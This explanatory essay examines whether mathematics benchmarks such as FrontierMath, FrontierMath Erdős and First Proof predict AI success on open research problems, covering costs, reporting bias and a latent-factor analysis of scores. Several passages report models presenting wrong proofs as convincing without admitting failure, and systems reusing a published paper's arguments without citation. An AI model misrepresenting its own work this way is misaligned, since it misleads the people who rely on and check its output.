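The objection is stronger when people use the proof as evidence of the model's ability, since the model may have remembered the proof as well as the answer. Luong and colleagues found that Grok 4 Heavy scored 76.2% on the 2025 USAMO problems but 11.1% on new ones. The new problems may have been harder, but Google's gold-medal system scored 69.0% on the USAMO problems and 61.1% on the new ones, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain Grok's gap. New problems remove most of this concern, because the model has to construct the proof even if it guessed the result first.

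How the model reached its answer also matters when nobody checks the proof in full. An argument written to fit an answer can look convincing but be wrong, and it seldom comes with a warning. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the Open Proof Corpus, only 114 included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and all but five of those came from o3.

A bad proof is not conclusive evidence of bad reasoning either. On IneqMath, models may have worked out some of the missing steps but omitted them from their answers. The low scores would then be a less accurate measure of what the models could do, but users would still receive an incomplete argument.

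## Do test scores predict success in research mathematics?

By September 2026 the best models were solving about 94% of the problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, according to Todd's review of AI forecasts. That month Epoch AI published the first results for FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems. Five leading models had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

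One of those four was Claude Fable 5, which Levent Alpöge had used in July, as Adamczewski and Bloom note, to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question about when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. In May an OpenAI system had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 20 November Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls the hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

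### Two solutions from 68 attempts

Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems posed by Erdős, of which 652 were open in August 2026. For the benchmark, he picked the problems he thought were hardest and most interesting. A human solution to any of them had to merit a paper in a high-level journal. He admits the choice is personal and leans towards his favourite topics.

Problem 1, from 1931, is among the easiest to state. Every selection of numbers from the set 1, 2, 4, 8 has a different total. The same is true of 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of $n$ positive whole numbers is at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$.

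A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, within 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247. It also disproved problem 1, but that cost $405 and doesn't count towards the score. (OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, and Epoch AI's stand-in prices were too low, so the failed attempts actually ran to about $550 each.)

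The 3% looks stable for this model on these problems. Across all of Epoch AI's attempts, including later ones with other budgets and settings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 ten times out of ten, always for less than $300. It solved three more problems at least once, including problem 1, but all 172 attempts at 56 other problems failed. Together, the attempts cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the scored run.

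The five models had scored between about 73% and 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, and only the highest scorer solved any of the research problems. One successful model out of five is too few to establish a correlation, and the Tier 4 scores did not indicate how few problems that model would solve.

The drop makes sense because somebody already knows the answer to every question in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–4, whereas the Erdős problems had remained unsolved after decades of human work and months of attempts with AI. Bloom also estimates that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre, which he couldn't include because they were no longer open. Including them would raise the share solved by AI to between 7% and 10%, although no single model solved them all on one budget.

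Lean makes the task harder still. Epoch AI gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, where the written disproof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. The Lean version was so long mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the written version could cite. A model could find a correct argument and still reach its spending limit before formalising it.

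### What an announcement leaves out

Tao (2026), a Fields Medal winner, complains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that most public evidence about AI's mathematical ability comes from uncontrolled conditions. He names four shortcomings: reporting bias, undisclosed costs, undisclosed human help and overlap with earlier literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth, the lack of comparisons between models.

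| Shortcoming | What readers can't tell | What a fixed benchmark changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting bias | How many problems the AI failed to solve | Testers report every problem |
| Undisclosed cost | How many attempts and how much computing a solution took | Every attempt has the same published limit |
| Human guidance | Whether a person supplied the key idea | Models work alone |
| Prior literature | How much of the solution already existed | Nothing, unless the problems are open |
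| No comparison between models | Whether another model could have done the same | All models get the same problems |

A fixed benchmark therefore removes every shortcoming except the overlap with earlier literature. Using open problems partly addresses that overlap, but becomes less effective as people publish solutions. The results page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, and a fair test of a model trained after that date would have to exclude them.

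Fixing the conditions also limits what a score can show. In practice, mathematicians who use AI give it hints, change its approach and spend more on promising attempts, so the 3% result is weak evidence of what a mathematician and GPT-6 Astra could achieve together.

### Success rates on other open problems

Unlike most announcements, OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 came with a rough count of failures. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published 372 results, or 9%. Of these results, 63% are listed as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems posed, and about 42% come with a Lean proof. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

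The release does less well on Tao's other criteria. OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the results. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result, excluding failures. OpenAI posed about 11 problems for every result it published, so if failures cost as much as successes, each result cost between $1,100 and $11,000. The top of that range is close to the $10,000 per solution that Adamczewski and Bloom calculate for GPT-6 Astra.

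Other researchers have tested AI on whole collections of problems without picking out the hardest. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports that an AI agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The Erdős figure counts formal statements, some of which are parts or variants of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four complete problems unambiguously resolved.

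The most direct way to avoid reporting bias is to test models on a random sample of problems. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) randomly selected 200 recent mathematics papers containing conjectures and took one conjecture from each. GPT-5.6 Sol tried every conjecture, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried those still unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that remained after both. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed a review by another copy of the same model. The median cost of an attempt was between $0.41 and $1.71.

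| Problems | How the set was chosen | Resolved | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 Erdős conjectures | For difficulty and interest | 2 (3%) | Lean |
| 353 Erdős statements | Already formalised | 9 (3%) | Lean |
| 492 number-sequence conjectures | From an encyclopedia | 44 (9%) | Lean |
| About 4,000 open problems | By OpenAI | 372, some only in part (9%) | Lean for 42% of results |
| 200 recent conjectures | At random | About 105 (53%) | A language model |

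The 53% is hard to compare with the other figures because no expert checked the solutions and many of the conjectures were easy to settle. Of the counterexamples from the first two rounds that passed review, about 60% were standard examples that a specialist would know to try. One was the trivial group, which has a single element. In such cases the authors had probably forgotten to exclude the example, so the model refuted what they wrote instead of what they meant. Still, some of the solutions were at least moderately novel, and even a much lower true rate would be remarkable at a dollar or two per attempt.

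So the choice of problems can move the success rate from 3% to about 50%, which is enough to explain why scores can be high on one set and very low on another. It doesn't explain why the Erdős problems began to be solved so quickly in the autumn. By the end of October, the number solved was 12 higher than the number GPT-6 Astra had solved in all of Epoch AI's attempts, and OpenAI's release accounts for many of them.

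Money is an unlikely explanation, since OpenAI's estimated cost per result is in the same range as Epoch AI's limit. Human guidance may not explain much either. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt. The main reason is probably the greater ability of the unreleased model. The contributions are harder to separate for the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge worked with models that outsiders can't test.

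### Three rounds of First Proof

First Proof tests AI on problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. This keeps the answers out of the training data and guarantees that every problem can be solved. The first round, in February 2026, used ten questions from the organisers' own research (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). They posted the answers in encrypted form, and anyone could try the questions for a week. The organisers did not run the systems or grade the solutions.

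Most of the shortcomings Tao identified remained. OpenAI said that for some problems people had chosen the best of a few attempts to submit, and that its process was not a properly controlled evaluation. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the companies' internal systems did far better than their public models.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter second round. Mathematicians from many fields contributed problems with proofs of at most eight pages. Before the test, the contributors gave their problems to several leading models for up to 30 minutes. They discarded two problems that turned out to follow quickly from published results, and no model solved any of the final ten in these trials. The organisers then ran four systems with no human input and a limit of 24 hours. They accepted only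 systems built on public models and, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, turned down offers to test companies' internal models.

Two or three experts judged each solution without knowing which system had written it. They rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass. The experts could call a mathematical gap minor only if they were so sure a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to check the fix.

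For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution. The best system was ProofCouncil, an academic system that makes many calls to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and other models. Howlett gives its score as six or seven, because some solutions were on the border between minor and major revisions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own scored four or five.

The time people had needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. A problem about random processes had taken three specialists four to five weeks, but one system solved it with a new method that impressed the referees. No system came close to solving a problem in metric geometry that had taken Larry Guth about two weeks of part-time work.

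The systems did best on problems that resembled published work. Three of them solved a problem about Möbius bands by translating a 2025 paper by Richard Schwartz into a new setting. Two reused his labels and arguments without citing the paper. These solutions passed because the mathematics was correct, but the organisers say that a human who submitted such work would have been accused of plagiarism.

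First Proof ran a third round in October, with ten new problems and proofs of up to 12 pages. This time wrong answers lost points, to encourage systems to give no answer when they had no proof.

| Round | System | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 4–5 of 10 | $117 |
| June | ProofCouncil | 6–7 of 10 | $3,186 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| October | ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
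| October | Humanize, built on Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | About $2,000 |

A gain of two problems between rounds could easily be chance, since a score of 70% on ten problems has a standard error of about 14 points and each round used new problems. The fall in cost is much clearer, as is the failure of Humanize, the only system built on a model that anyone can download. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

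These results are closer to FrontierMath scores than to the 3% on Erdős problems, which makes sense because both First Proof and FrontierMath use problems that someone has already solved. So a high FrontierMath score is a reasonable sign that a model can prove many research results of moderate length, but a much worse guide to whether it can settle a question that specialists have tried and failed to answer for decades.

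### Do the tests share a common ability?

Models that do well on one mathematics test usually do well on others, and it's tempting to conclude that the tests all measure mathematical reasoning. Psychologists have a standard way to study such patterns, called a latent-factor model. It treats test scores as the visible effects of a few hidden abilities. If $x_{mj}$ is the score of model $m$ on test $j$, then

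$$x_{mj} = \mu_j + \sum_k \lambda_{jk} f_{mk} + \varepsilon_{mj}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the average score on the test, $f_{mk}$ is how much of ability $k$ the model has, $\lambda_{jk}$ is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and $\varepsilon_{mj}$ is measurement error. Only the scores are known. The researcher looks for the fewest abilities that reproduce the correlations between tests.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, on subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection of reasoning and language tasks. Kearns found one dominant factor using the usual latent-factor model, but it appeared to reflect little more than size, since larger language models did better on nearly everything.

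A small calculation shows how size alone can make tests agree. Suppose scores on test A have a correlation of 0.9 with model size and scores on test B have a correlation of 0.8. Even if the tests had nothing else in common, their scores would have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with each other. To see what remains once size is held constant, a researcher can calculate the partial correlation,

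$$r_{AB\cdot s} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{As}\,r_{Bs}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{As}^2)(1-r_{Bs}^2)}},$$

where $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between the tests and $r_{As}$ and $r_{Bs}$ are their correlations with size. If $r_{AB}$ is 0.72, the result is zero. If it is 0.80, the result is only about 0.31.

But simply subtracting the effect of size would go too far, because larger models may do better precisely because they reason better. Kearns therefore lets size influence the abilities, and lets the abilities influence the scores. In outline, the extra equation is

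$$f_{mk} = \beta_k s_m + u_{mk},$$

where $s_m$ is the logarithm of the model's size, $\beta_k$ is the effect of size on ability $k$, and $u_{mk}$ is the part of the ability that size doesn't explain. This model fitted the data better for its complexity than the usual one, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tests left out of the fitting more accurately than a rival method that estimates abilities from scores without allowing for measurement error.

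The study is good evidence that the scores reflect several abilities with some predictive power, but it doesn't show that one of them is mathematical reasoning. The statistical analysis produces numbers, and a researcher has to decide what ability to name them after. Anything that raises scores on several tests at once will look like a common ability, including contamination, practice with the same answer format, or better reading of long questions. The study also used open models and included no research problems.

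Extending it to research would require results from many models whose success on open problems varies widely, and four scores of zero and one of 3% aren't enough to fit anything. Existing scores do show that no single ability accounts for all the rankings. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, 170, on Epoch AI's combined index of mathematics tests, but trails Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software index.

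### Is solving problems the right thing to measure?

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They said this harms mathematics because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

Tao's essay argues that solving a hard problem used to bring other benefits, usually including new techniques, trained students and better textbooks, so mathematicians could count solutions as a rough measure of progress. He expects that link to weaken when AI companies pursue solutions for their own sake. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. A solution adds to understanding only after people do the slower work of verifying it,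 explaining it clearly, persuading other mathematicians to use it and fitting it into the standard theory. Tao points to the dozens of AI-written proofs on sites such as Bloom's, many probably correct, that no expert has yet vouched for.

Others regard solved open problems as the strongest evidence of ability. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls them an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. Many mathematicians reacted similarly to the October release. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that one result had seemed to him "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised a technique of his own in the solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. Human mathematicians also do much of their work by recombining known ideas in this way.

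djbinder's count in December gives this side its best numbers. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so AI hasn't succeeded merely by hunting for exceptions.

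Because the count covers a whole list of problems, it avoids much of the reporting bias in single announcements. It doesn't fix the other shortcomings Tao identified, since it includes work by any model with any budget and any amount of human help. It shows what AI companies and mathematicians can achieve with the best systems, but is much less informative about how a particular public model will do on a particular problem.

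The two sides are mostly answering different questions. A correct solution to a famous open problem is very strong evidence that a system can do difficult mathematics, whether or not anyone learns from it. But the medallists are right that it may leave mathematicians with little new understanding. GPT-6 Astra's disproof of problem 1 builds a sequence of tables of numbers with special properties. Lean confirmed the proof, but Bloom still had to figure out how the argument worked. He found it more natural to use lattices, which are regular grids of points, and he describes his written explanation as a placeholder until human experts prepare a full paper.
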